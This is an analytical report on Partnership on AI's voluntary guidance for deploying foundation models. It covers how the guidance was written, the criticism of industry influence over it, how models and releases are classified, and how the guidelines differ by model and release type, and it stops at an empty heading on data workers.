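# Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment

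## What is the guidance, and who wrote it?

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a set of voluntary recommendations for organisations that train large, general-use AI models and make them available to others. Partnership on AI (PAI), which published it, is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. PAI released the guidance for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, eight days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit. The text contains 22 guidelines, which range from probing a model for dangerous uses before release to paying the people who label training data more than the local living wage. How many apply depends on the model's capability and how its developer releases it.

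Nobody enforces the guidance, which PAI intended to complement regulation. PAI presented it as a framework for further work rather than "a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation". PAI also called it a living document, and in July 2024 published a companion text on openly released models.

### Terms and scope

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt or build on for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, and other foundation models produce images, speech or computer code. Many products can be built on one model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them.

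*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* addresses only model providers, the organisations that train foundation models and make them available. The online edition lists six kinds of actor, from suppliers of chips and cloud computing to consumers and the people whom AI systems affect, and providers are one of the six. The guidance covers a chatbot that a provider runs on its own model, but not an app that another firm builds on that model, although the provider is supposed to give that firm proper documentation. PAI's reasons for focusing on providers were that they have an outsized influence on everyone downstream, that they had neither regulation nor shared practice to go by, and that people in several sectors already wanted norms for them.

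Training a model produces a set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Much of the debate about safe release is about who gets the weights. A provider can keep them on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. The provider can then watch for misuse, set limits and cut off customers. It can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but it then loses these controls. Partnership on AI points out that a developer that has released its weights effectively cannot shut down the systems other people build from them.

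People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. They may do this to improve its legal drafting, or to undo its safety training. PAI suggests that providers use red teaming (deliberately trying to make the model fail or cause harm) to check before release whether fine-tuning could undo the safety training.

The term "capability threshold" comes from the companies' own safety policies. It means a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to specified safeguards or to stopping. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy built on such thresholds in September 2023, a month before PAI released its guidance.

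The guidance's risk map covers harms as varied as models giving instructions for making bioweapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, biased outputs, people's over-reliance on chatbots, the treatment of data workers and damage to the environment. PAI separates model risk, which lies in the foundation model itself (a bias in the training data, say), from application risk, which arises when somebody builds a product on it. It also separates known risks, for which there is evidence or past experience, from speculative ones that nobody has yet observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. PAI chose this breadth deliberately and cites it when defending how it wrote the text.

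### Partnership on AI

Technology companies founded PAI. On 28 September 2016, Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the five firms were setting up a non-profit to "advance public understanding" of artificial intelligence. Apple joined in 2017.

Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 119 partner organisations in 17 countries: 74 from civil society, 26 academic and 19 from industry. The total had reached 128 a year later, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024*, and 13 more organisations joined in 2025. The latest list, in Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF and the Wikimedia Foundation. Anthropic is on neither the 2023 list nor the latest one, although its staff helped to draft the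 guidance.

Companies account for a larger share of PAI's revenue than of its membership. They supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025, and philanthropy supplied the other 47%. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2023*, which covers the year PAI wrote the guidance, lists Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its funders.

PAI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out rules meant to limit corporate funders' influence on its work. Its main corporate funding goes to general running costs, so a donor cannot use it to pay for a particular project. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Directors approve the overall strategy, but PAI states that they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects.

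Seven of the fourteen directors on PAI's 2023 board came from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, six came from non-profit or public bodies, and one came from OpenAI. The board was therefore evenly split between companies and non-profit or public bodies only if OpenAI counts as a non-profit. PAI included OpenAI among its 74 civil society partners that year, presumably because a non-profit stood at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure.

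### From "Shared Protocols" to the guidance

The guidance grew out of PAI's Safety Critical AI Steering Committee, which began meeting in 2022. PAI dated the committee's formation to December 2022 in a July 2023 timeline, but wrote in April 2023 that it had already been meeting for six months. In *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, PAI listed members from the Alan Turing Institute, the ACLU, Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, among others. The committee looked for areas where joint action could do the most good and chose deployment, the stage between a finished model and its users. How a company releases a model affects how far it spreads and what harm it can do afterwards. PAI counted the possibility of halting a deployment altogether as part of this stage.

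PAI had done related work before. In 2021 it published recommendations on anticipating harm when researchers publish AI papers, and in February 2023 it launched a framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI generates or alters).

The main drafting began with a workshop that IBM hosted on 11 and 12 April 2023. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Generative AI. Let's get started …* gives the workshop's title as "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models". The fullest description comes from PAI's newsletter, which Boucher, a critic, quoted on his blog. Forty experts attended, including representatives of 12 model providers. The providers gave short talks about their own deployment decisions and difficulties, so participants had the companies' accounts of their existing practices from the first day. Group work followed, and PAI then sent its subscribers a link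 to a "Version 0" of the protocols.

For the next few months the project was called "Shared Protocols". Meanwhile, in July 2023, the Biden administration announced promises from seven companies, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists eight commitments under three broad duties: to make sure products are safe before release, to secure models and systems, and to earn public trust. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

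The July commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than anything the industry then had, which left out every model already in use. PAI's guidance covers existing models as well as future ones. At the time, however, PAI's complaint was about who had been involved. *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, PAI's response to the announcement, welcomed the commitments, argued that "more voices are needed" to give them impact and accountability, and promised PAI's own text for October.

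PAI's board discussed the project with outside experts in mid-July, and in the same month PAI set up a dedicated working group, which met through the summer. Madhulika Srikumar, who led PAI's work on AI safety, ran the effort. The guidance names fifteen members of the group:

| Where they worked | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Companies (8 people) | Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
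| Research and policy institutes (5) | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), The Future Society |
| PAI itself (2) | Partnership on AI |

Of the seven companies that had made promises to the White House in July, all but Amazon and Inflection therefore had staff in the group. PAI also consulted a wider circle of people, but its documents describe the size of that circle differently. The guidance refers to stakeholders from more than 40 institutions, while the annual report refers to more than 50 organisations and, on the same page, to "50+ experts and model providers".

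By October the text had its present name. PAI launched it at its first Policy Forum, part of the AI Fringe, a programme of independent events around the British summit. In the launch announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) called it the first comprehensive guidance for model providers and invited comments until 15 January 2024. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, later attended the summit, representing civil society.

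After the list of contributors, PAI says that the text should not be read as representing the views of the individuals who worked on it or of their organisations. Such disclaimers are normal for a document with many contributors, some of whom might have been unable to take part without one. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the other organisations therefore helped to write the guidance without agreeing to it.

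### The objection to company authorship

More than half of this working group worked for the kind of company that the guidance addresses, and people seldom write rules that hurt their employers. A second worry is that, even if everyone acts in good faith, present practice becomes the standard when providers describe what they already do and a committee writes it up. PAI's rationale lends this some support, since it hoped that providers would use the process to "highlight, share, and further develop emerging internal best practices".

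Access Now, a human rights organisation that works on digital technology, had made a related complaint about PAI three years earlier. It announced its resignation on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a partner. In its letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" within PAI and that it had not seen PAI change the attitude of member companies. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition, and concluded that the members disagreed too widely for PAI ever to call for such bans. The letter predates the guidance, so it is not evidence of how the guidance was drafted in 2023. But its last point still applies, because a group with eight company employees in it was unlikely to produce a list of things that companies must never build.

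PAI's case for working this way started from how little was known. In April 2023 nobody agreed on which risks of large models mattered most or how to reduce them, and PAI argued that voluntary norms were worth having while the technology's effects were still unclear. Most of the people who had faced actual release decisions worked at the companies. PAI also contrasted its method with the alternatives of the time, which were policies that each company wrote for itself and talks between companies and governments. In *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, PAI complained that policymakers had too often left other voices out. Srikumar said at the launch that the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities", which in 2023 often disagreed about whether to worry about bioweapons or about bias and labour conditions. A company writing alone could have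 left out one community's concerns.

*Regulating Reality* (2025) defends the method more generally. Claire Leibowicz, who wrote it, works at PAI and studied its projects on synthetic media. She acknowledges that PAI's closeness to industry frustrates some people. She responds that most partners are civil society organisations, and that many of them seek to work with companies because it gives their own work more technical merit.

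The recommendations count against the crude version of the objection, which is that the working group set out to protect its members' employers. PAI recommends that providers at first restrict access to the most advanced models, although Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its leading models, had a seat in the group. It also recommends that companies disclose their planned tests before they start developing a model, and that they measure and publish environmental impacts and severe risks to jobs. But these recommendations put little burden on the companies, because the guidance isn't binding and its disclaimer avoids even the appearance that the contributors' employers have promised anything.

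Organisations could sign up by name to PAI's synthetic media framework, and 18 had done so by the time of the 2023 annual report. PAI had no signatories to report for the model guidance, but it did report more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners in their own work.

All ten people with statements of support on the guidance's web page were involved with PAI or the guidance. Six were PAI directors or, in the case of Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, its founding chair. Of the other four, two sat on the steering committee and two were in the working group. Joelle Pineau, then vice president of AI research at Meta and vice-chair of PAI's board, called the guidance one of the most comprehensive and nuanced frameworks for building and releasing models "through an open approach". Jerremy Holland of Apple praised the process as chair of PAI's board. He had also been a member of the working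 group, which is slightly at odds with the rule that directors keep out of the substance of projects. The most reserved statement is from Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee. She first said that updated regulation of documented harms was urgently needed, then described the guidance as a critical contribution to public discussion.

Apart from Boucher, outsiders have written little about the process. He had spent eight years in online trust and safety work, and had sent PAI a worked example of its synthetic media recommendations, only to receive what he took as a polite dismissal. He wrote his post about the April workshop partly out of that annoyance, as he more or less admits. But he also makes the serious charges that the experts in the room had a financial interest in the result and that PAI had left out people who use the tools but belong to no important institution.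 The public comment period later let such people respond, but to a text that others had already framed. McKay, in *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment*, covered the launch for the trade press and repeated PAI's description of the process without questioning it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists the guidance in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, with PAI's own summary as the description.

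Criticism of the method in general is easier to find, though most of it concerns other bodies. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, argue that governments have opened their AI summits to civil society and academics but given them limited influence. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* more bluntly calls technology firms "private legislators". *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that when processes gather views from the public, participants mostly select themselves, so the results have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. That would apply to PAI's comment period too.

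PAI's staff know these arguments. In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI*, Park writes as PAI's head of inclusive research that stakeholder engagement without advocates for social equity can turn into "ethics-washing." By that standard, the working group's representation looks weak. Its five outside members all came from research and policy institutes, and none came from a trade union or a group representing people harmed by AI systems. The ACLU was on the steering committee, not the working group.

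## How does the guidance sort models and releases?

PAI delivers its guidelines through a form on its website. The developer picks one of three model types and one of four release types, which gives twelve possible combinations, or cells. The developer also indicates whether the release is a significant update to an earlier model. The page then displays the guidelines that match these answers, which nobody reviews for accuracy.

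### Model types

Partnership on AI gives a short description of each model type, a few test questions and some examples:

| Model type | Description | Test questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized (in full, Specialized Narrow Purpose) | Built for a narrow task, with limited general abilities and less potential for harm | Does it have a narrow, well-defined domain or task? Are its abilities less useful in other contexts? Is the risk of misuse lower? | Music generators |
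| Advanced (Advanced Narrow and General Purpose) | Generates text, images, audio or video, for one task or many; also some narrow models in biology, science and other high-consequence fields | Can it generate content that people struggle to tell from reality? Could misuse lead to impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it useful across contexts? Does it combine several modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images)? | Text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generators, GitHub Copilot, scientific models, GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Bard, Llama |
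| Frontier (Paradigm-shifting or Frontier) | A cutting-edge general-purpose model that significantly advances on the state of the art | Are its capabilities significantly beyond the current state of the art? Does its size or computing power greatly exceed current standards? Does it show self-learning beyond that of current AI? Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world? | "Extremely large multimodal models" |

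Under PAI's guidance, a model can fit a type if the answer to just one of that type's questions is yes. If a model still does not fit into one type, the developer should choose the type with higher capability.

These two rules favor higher classifications. A text-to-speech system does one well-defined job, which is enough to make it Specialized. But it may also produce speech that listeners take for a real person's, which is enough to make it Advanced. The higher type applies, and PAI lists text-to-speech as Advanced.

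Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a checklist for openly released Advanced models, divides the Advanced type into two subtypes. One consists of general-purpose models such as chatbots. The other consists of models with a single task or modality, or with a high-consequence field such as biology. A fairly small model that works only on biological data can therefore have the same type as a large chatbot, in line with PAI's aim to avoid "solely equating model size or generality with risk". Size appears in just one test question, as one of four ways a model can qualify as Frontier.

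Generality matters more than PAI's remark suggests, though. Usefulness across contexts alone makes a model Advanced, so a small, fairly weak chatbot has the same type as GPT-4. PAI also describes Frontier models as general-purpose, which makes it unclear how to classify an unprecedented narrow model. A protein-design model far ahead of all others would meet the first Frontier test but not fit the description. Its developer should choose Frontier under the tie-break, but a developer who read only the description would choose Advanced.

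### Release types and updates

Open Access means the public gets at least the model's weights. The provider may also release code and training data, charge for a licence, or run the model on its own servers for customers who don't want to download it.

With Restricted API and Hosted Access, people use the model through the provider's API, cloud platform or interface without getting a copy of it. In Closed Development, only the company's staff and a few outside testers have access. PAI describes this as a confidential stage before any public release.

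A Research Release demonstrates a concept or technique, or shares a fine-tuned version of an existing model, so that others can learn from it. PAI again requires only one of these signs: the provider is showing research artifacts such as demos, commercial use would take significant further work, or the model is less capable and robust than commercial equivalents. Small individual projects don't count. The other three release types are for full production models.

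Some of these definitions overlap. A university group that fine-tunes Llama and publishes the resulting weights seems to fit both Open Access and Research Release. PAI gives a tie-break for model types but none for release types, so the group would have to decide for itself which guidelines to follow.

PAI has also blurred the meaning of Closed Development since 2023. PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) applies the label to models that companies build directly into products without releasing them, as they already do with recommender systems. The public could use such a product for years, whereas the original definition limited access to staff and testers. PAI's checklist for closed frontier models, published the same month, doesn't settle the meaning because it prints the definition of Restricted access in place of the one for Closed Development.

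A developer that plans to widen access gradually should select the current stage and return to the form as its plans progress. One model might go from Closed to Restricted to Open, with a different set of guidelines at each stage.

The update step covers changes to the model itself. An update is significant if it drastically improves the model's architecture, knowledge, modalities or capabilities, poses new risks that need evaluation, or meaningfully widens the model's possible uses, good or bad. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. Connecting a database requires no retraining, so an update can be significant without changing the weights. The form then displays the guidelines for the chosen cell, with a recommendation to revisit them as appropriate.

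Ticking the update box on the form doesn't change the model type. If a company gives its chatbot the ability to operate a computer, the company has to go back to the first step and notice that a Frontier question now applies. The form also has no step for changes outside the model, such as rival models overtaking it.

### The map of risks

PAI maps sixteen risks by whether they are model or application risks and whether they are known or speculative. Besides those already mentioned, they include hallucination (a model presenting falsehoods as fact), toxic language, loss of privacy, automated surveillance, fraud and sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. The map also includes technical weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. PAI groups the risks into malicious uses, societal risks and other risks, and acknowledges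 that the map is incomplete.

Who should act on a risk, and how, depends on whether it is a model risk or an application risk, and whether it is known or speculative. Providers can address model risks directly. They share responsibility for application risks with other developers, so PAI asks them to address only some of these, through measures such as documentation and labelling synthetic media. Known risks are usually easier to predict and measure than speculative ones, where a provider often has to find out first whether the risk exists.

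The map explains why the guidelines cover so much, but it isn't used directly to sort models and releases. Developers don't enter their model's risks on the form. A company with a voice-cloning model (where the obvious worry is fraud) gets the same guidelines as a company with a programming model (where it is cyberattacks) if they release their models in the same way. PAI leaves the companies to decide which risks deserve the most attention.

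### Three models on the form

PAI's only example of a Specialized model, a music generator, may count as Advanced under PAI's own questions. It meets the Specialized tests because it works in one domain and is little use outside it. But one Advanced question is whether people would struggle to tell a model's output from reality, and PAI says this covers audio and applies even to narrow models. A generator whose songs pass for recordings of human singers meets that test, and does so more clearly if it can imitate a particular singer. The tie-break then makes it Advanced.

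GPT-4 is easier to classify. It handles text and images and is useful in many contexts, and PAI lists it by name as Advanced. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through ChatGPT and an API, so its release type is Restricted.

PAI named no existing model as Frontier, not even GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before the guidance came out. GPT-4 was then among the strongest models available, so the class was probably meant for future models. PAI's companion text on open models supports this reading. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes "current state-of-the-art models" in almost the same terms as PAI's Advanced type.

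Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the hardest of the three to sort. Moonshot announced it in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company has since published the weights and tools for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions). The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes long programming sessions with "minimal human oversight", in which the model runs terminal tools by issuing text commands that a computer carries out.

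K3's release type is clearly Open Access. Going by PAI's examples, its model type looks Advanced, because it is a chatbot with open weights, like Llama, and handles text, images and video. It also doesn't seem to advance the state of the art, since Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Going through the test questions would give a different answer. Moonshot offers K3 through its own coding product and released agent tools with the weights, so it lets the model execute commands. A single yes answer can be enough to classify a model as Frontier, and the guidance assigns the higher type in doubtful cases.

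Frontier is the better answer under the web form's wording. PAI's staff have read it this way too. Srikumar and colleagues wrote that PAI's advice to begin with restricted access covers models "enabling direct real-world actions (agentic systems)". But PAI loosened the test a few months later. Under its November 2024 checklist for restricted frontier models, a model "could be considered" Frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria. The criterion about real-world actions now mentions agentic AI by name, but it is no longer clear that meeting it alone is enough. The web form still has the older wording.

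People could also disagree about the other Frontier questions. Moonshot calls K3 the first open model in the "3T" class, a reference to the trillions of parameters (individual numbers) in its weights. That size exceeds the standard for open models, but PAI doesn't specify whether to compare it with closed models too, or explain what it means by "self-learning". The answer to the question about commands depends on what the provider makes available. If Moonshot had published the same weights without any tools or products, it could have answered no, and other people could then have written the tools.

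Two careful readers could classify K3 differently, and the classification matters a lot for an open-weight model. PAI has guidelines for publishing the weights of an Advanced model, but it recommends that providers of Frontier models withhold the weights at first. A company that wants to publish its weights therefore has a reason to classify its model as Advanced.

### How models leave the Frontier class

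Three of the four Frontier questions compare a model with others of its time. Suppose a company trains a model well ahead of all others, classifies it as Frontier and doesn't release the weights. Two years later, rival models have overtaken it, and the company considers publishing the weights. When the company fills in the form again, its answers to those three questions change. The model is now classified as Advanced unless it executes commands, even though any ability it had to help somebody write malware remains.

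The change may come much sooner than that. Once a company releases a model that is ahead of all others, that model becomes the state of the art. PAI doesn't fix the date for the comparison, so a competitor that releases an equally capable model a month later could reasonably answer that its model makes no significant advance, and choose Advanced.

The question about executing commands has the opposite problem, because the answer is yes for more and more models. This ability was unusual in 2023, but by September 2026 OpenAI was promoting its new model's ability to use a customer's computer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Small models can do this too. The smallest model in the *Holo3.1* (2026) computer-use family has 0.8 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than Kimi K3, and is meant for cheap, private use on people's own machines. Taken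 literally, PAI's form would classify it as Frontier, although nobody would describe a model of that size as paradigm-shifting.

PAI has a reasonable defence of the moving boundary. In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Partnership on AI (2024) explained that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in frontier models, which therefore present more "unknown unknowns". On this view, the Frontier class is for models that people know little about, and a model can properly leave it after wide use and testing. This defence works when fears turn out to be groundless, but not when testing confirms a danger, since people then know more about the model but are no safer. Such a model would normally still count as Advanced, because one of the Advanced questions is about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but it would lose the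 extra caution that PAI reserves for Frontier models.

A flexible definition also has practical advantages. Any fixed limit on size or computing power goes out of date, and it may be a poor guide to danger anyway. Partnership on AI noted that researchers disagreed about how well the computing limit in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tracked what frontier models could do. That kind of limit would not cover Holo3.1. PAI also argued that tailoring measures to the model spares providers of less risky models unnecessary work. Some companies' policies instead set fixed levels of dangerous ability. But in July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that risk thresholds which might count against open release were "not yet articulated", so PAI could hardly have adopted an agreed set in 2023.

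Partnership on AI promised in 2023 to keep its model and release types current, but the web form's examples of chatbots still include Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024.

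## What does the guidance ask of developers in each case?

PAI sorts its 22 guidelines into four groups: five on research and development, six on the period before deployment, four on the period after deployment, and seven on effects on society, which apply throughout a model's life. It gives guidelines for eleven of the twelve cells. For the twelfth, Frontier × Open, it has only a short note advising providers to restrict access at first. The table paraphrases each guideline and shows how many of the eleven cells include it.

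| Stage | Guideline | Cells (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Scan for new risks | 11 |
| | Iterate responsibly: forecast, start small, test, release in limited settings first | 3 |
| | Find and fix security weaknesses that could lead to leaks or unauthorised access | 11 |
| | Produce a pre-systems card disclosing planned tests and risk management | 1 |
| | Set up risk management, including rules on when not to release | 11 |
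| Pre-deployment | Evaluate the model internally for safety | 11 |
| | Let outside researchers evaluate it | 4 |
| | Carry out red teaming and share the findings | 4 |
| | Report publicly on the model's impacts and "key ingredients" | 8 |
| | Give documentation to developers who build on the model | 5 |
| | Set up safeguards against unsafe uses | 8 |
| Post-deployment | Monitor the model in use | 8 |
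| | Report safety incidents and let others report them | 3 |
| | Set rules for retiring the model | 4 |
| | Help develop standards for reports on usage and policy violations | 3 |
| Societal impact | Support third-party inspection of models and training data | 4 |
| | Source all labour responsibly, including data work | 11 |
| | Assess effects on human rights | 3 |
| | Collect feedback from developers, users and others affected | 5 |
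| | Measure and disclose environmental impacts | 6 |
| | Disclose synthetic content | 5 |
| | Measure and disclose severe risks to jobs | 1 |

Every combination of model type and release type that has any guidelines includes these five: security, risk management, internal evaluation, responsible labour and scanning for risks. They are the only guidelines for Specialized and Advanced models in Closed Development.

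### Baseline and recommended practices

Under each guideline, PAI lists baseline practices, which are a suggested minimum for meeting it, and recommended practices, which go further. For the security of an Advanced model behind an API, for example, the baseline is to adopt comprehensive cybersecurity standards when development starts, test for weaknesses (such as by trying to break in or checking whether somebody could corrupt the training data), and have a procedure for dealing with any weaknesses before release. PAI also recommends paying outsiders who report flaws, sharing lessons with other companies and regularly updating the model to close security holes.

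Many of the recommended practices involve working with others on methods, rather than meeting a stricter version of the baseline. For the internal evaluation of the same model, PAI's only recommendation beyond the minimum is to help industry, civil society and academia develop and standardise evaluations, which a company could do without testing its own model any better.

For some combinations of model and release type, a guideline has recommended practices but no baseline, so a provider can skip it and still meet every minimum that PAI suggests. This is true of the monitoring guideline for all Specialized models, and of the security guideline when a Specialized model is Closed or a Research Release.

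### How the number of guidelines varies

According to Partnership on AI, the guidelines are "more extensive for more capable models and more available release types". A simple test is to count them. Each cell in the next table gives the number of guidelines, followed in brackets by how many of them have at least one baseline practice. The columns run from the most to the least available release type, as in PAI's diagram.

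| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 (9) | 11 (10) | 8 (4) | 5 (3) |
| Advanced | 19 (18) | 19 (18) | 10 (8) | 5 (5) |
| Frontier | Advice only | 22 (22) | 13 (13) | 8 (8) |

The claim about capability holds in three of the four columns. In the Restricted and Research columns, the number of guidelines rises with each step up in model type. In the Closed column, Specialized and Advanced models have the same five guidelines, but two of them have no baseline for Specialized models. The number with a baseline therefore still rises, from three for Specialized models to five for Advanced and eight for Frontier. The Open column is the exception, but the missing guidelines for Frontier models there aren't a sign of leniency.

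The number of guidelines increases with availability only up to a point. It rises from Closed to Research to Restricted releases. Partnership on AI partly explained this in 2024, when it wrote that research releases don't need the same guardrails as deployments that could affect millions of users. But an Open release, which publishes the model's weights, makes a model more available than any other type of release does, and it never has more guidelines than a Restricted one.

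Open Specialized models even have one fewer guideline. The guidance omits third-party inspection for them, which means making the model and its data transparent enough for academics and civil society groups to audit. Perhaps PAI thought this unnecessary when anyone can download the model and examine it. But weights don't reveal the training data, and PAI keeps the guideline for open Advanced models.

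Open models have no extra guidelines, possibly because many of the measures work only while the provider controls the model. If so, the guideline counts reflect what a provider can still do and are a poor measure of the release's risk.

### Safeguards and monitoring from cell to cell

Advanced × Open and Advanced × Restricted have the same 19 headings, but the practices under them differ. The difference is clearest in the safeguards and monitoring guidelines, because both depend on how much control the provider has. The table gives PAI's minimum for each. None of the Closed cells includes either guideline. The Closed column has few guidelines overall, which matters most for models that a company uses only internally.

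| Cell | Minimum safeguards | Minimum monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized × Open | Safety features that users can't easily remove, if applicable | None |
| Specialized × Restricted | Built-in safety features, terms of use, limits on access | None |
| Specialized × Research | None | None |
| Advanced × Open | Licence that prohibits harmful uses; safety features that users can't easily remove | Follow user feedback; plan how to respond to problems |
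| Advanced × Restricted | Built-in safety features, terms of use, identity or eligibility checks and other limits on access, regular re-testing of these controls | Ongoing monitoring for misuse, unfairness and poor performance; plan how to respond to problems |
| Advanced × Research | None | Monitoring "as appropriate"; plan how to respond to problems |
| Frontier × Restricted | As for Advanced × Restricted | As for Advanced × Restricted, plus risks from combining the model with others |
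| Frontier × Research | Research licence, documentation on use, information about the safeguards | Ongoing monitoring; plan how to respond to problems |

A company that runs an Advanced model on its own servers can do everything on its list, such as limiting how many requests each customer may send and filtering the model's output. A company that publishes the weights has a shorter list but may not be able to achieve what is on it. Partnership on AI acknowledged in its 2024 checklist for open models that malicious fine-tuning can make built-in safety features less effective. It also warned that licences are hard to enforce, that usually only the rightsholder or its agent can do so, and that restrictive licences may push users towards models with fewer safeguards.

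The gap between open and Restricted models is even wider for monitoring. PAI suggests that providers of open models follow user feedback, for instance in forums and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This would reveal bugs and some kinds of bias but little deliberate misuse, because people who run frauds don't usually describe them in public. The provider of a Restricted model can look directly at the requests users send.

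PAI does ask more of open models in one respect. Its baseline for Advanced × Open includes red teaming to check whether fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training, while its baseline for Advanced × Restricted does not. This makes sense, since the provider of an open model has to find the problem before release or not at all. But this one difference is too little to support the claim that guidance grows with availability.

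Under Restricted access, the guidance for Advanced and Frontier models is also more similar than it looks from the counts. The minimum safeguards are identical. For Frontier models, PAI adds only the recommended practice of taking extra steps to make sure users read and understand the terms of use. Nearly all of PAI's extra precautions for Frontier models apply earlier, during development.

In a few places the guidance becomes weaker as models become more capable. For third-party inspection, it sets baseline practices for Specialized × Restricted but only recommended ones for Advanced × Restricted, so PAI's minimum is higher for a narrow model than for GPT-4. Among research releases, PAI's minimum for Advanced models includes comprehensive cybersecurity standards and a test of whether fine-tuning could undo the safety features, but the Frontier × Research cell includes neither. PAI doesn't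 explain these reversals, and they look more like drafting mistakes than deliberate choices. A provider that follows the form literally will apply the weaker minimums to its more capable models.

### Tests and disclosure before release

Internal evaluation is the most widely applicable form of testing in the guidance. The company tests for fairness, harmful outputs, and intended and foreseeable unintended uses, then changes its deployment plans based on the results. For Advanced and Frontier models, PAI wants the reviewers to come from several fields, including ethics, security and social science. For most Specialized models, this applies only where the use is sensitive, such as one that could injure somebody or affect their legal position.

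PAI asks for external evaluation of Advanced models under Open or Restricted release and Frontier models under Restricted or Research release. The provider should give outside researchers controlled access to the model before release, consult independent third parties to audit it, act on the risks they identify and keep records for its public reports. For Frontier models, PAI adds that evaluators should have enough access, computing power and time. Without these, an external evaluation can be nearly useless, since researchers with a few days and a rate-limited account may find nothing only because they couldn't test the model thoroughly. It is odd that PAI includes them in the minimum only for Frontier models.

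Red teaming is a separate guideline. For Advanced models, PAI's minimum includes hiring outside experts to attack the model, but choosing them in a way that secures their independence is only a recommended practice. For Frontier models with Restricted release, choosing them that way is part of the minimum.

Providers should also publish a "key ingredient list". PAI suggests the list "can include" the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the model's architecture, the approach to training data, and documentation, but it does not make any single ingredient compulsory. Providers should report the model's intended uses, risks and limitations, how they and others tested it, what they found, and where the tests fell short.

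The guidance on these disclosures is partly looser for Frontier models. Their providers may leave out ingredients where sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm", and PAI recommends that they start with the information users most rely on and disclose more over time. However, the minimum for Frontier × Restricted includes disclosing potential effects on the environment and on labour. The exception for harmful details is reasonable, as a precise account of how to build a dangerous model could help someone copy it. But the provider decides what counts as sufficient risk, and it may also want to keep those details from competitors.

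### Incidents and retirement

Once a model is available, PAI wants providers of Advanced models (Open or Restricted) and of Frontier × Restricted models to set up secure channels for outsiders to report safety incidents, and to give employees a way to report them too. Providers should also notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI doesn't supply the criteria, and it notes that baseline practices in this area were still emerging. It also recommends contributing anonymised data to shared incident databases, which might show that a fault each company thought was a one-off is common.

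For the most serious problems, providers of Advanced and Frontier models under Restricted access should decide in advance when they would take one of three steps:

- **Restrict:** allow only a smaller set of uses.
- **Suspend:** stop all use for a time while the company fixes the problem.
- **Retire:** take the model out of service for good.

Steps short of retirement are useful because a company with thousands of customers will be reluctant to shut a model down over a fault in one use, and it can block that use instead. Providers of open Advanced models have weaker options, since they can only stop hosting the model or change its licence to limit further use. PAI recommends monitoring retired models for security problems and later effects. This advice suits open models especially well.

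### Pay and conditions for data workers

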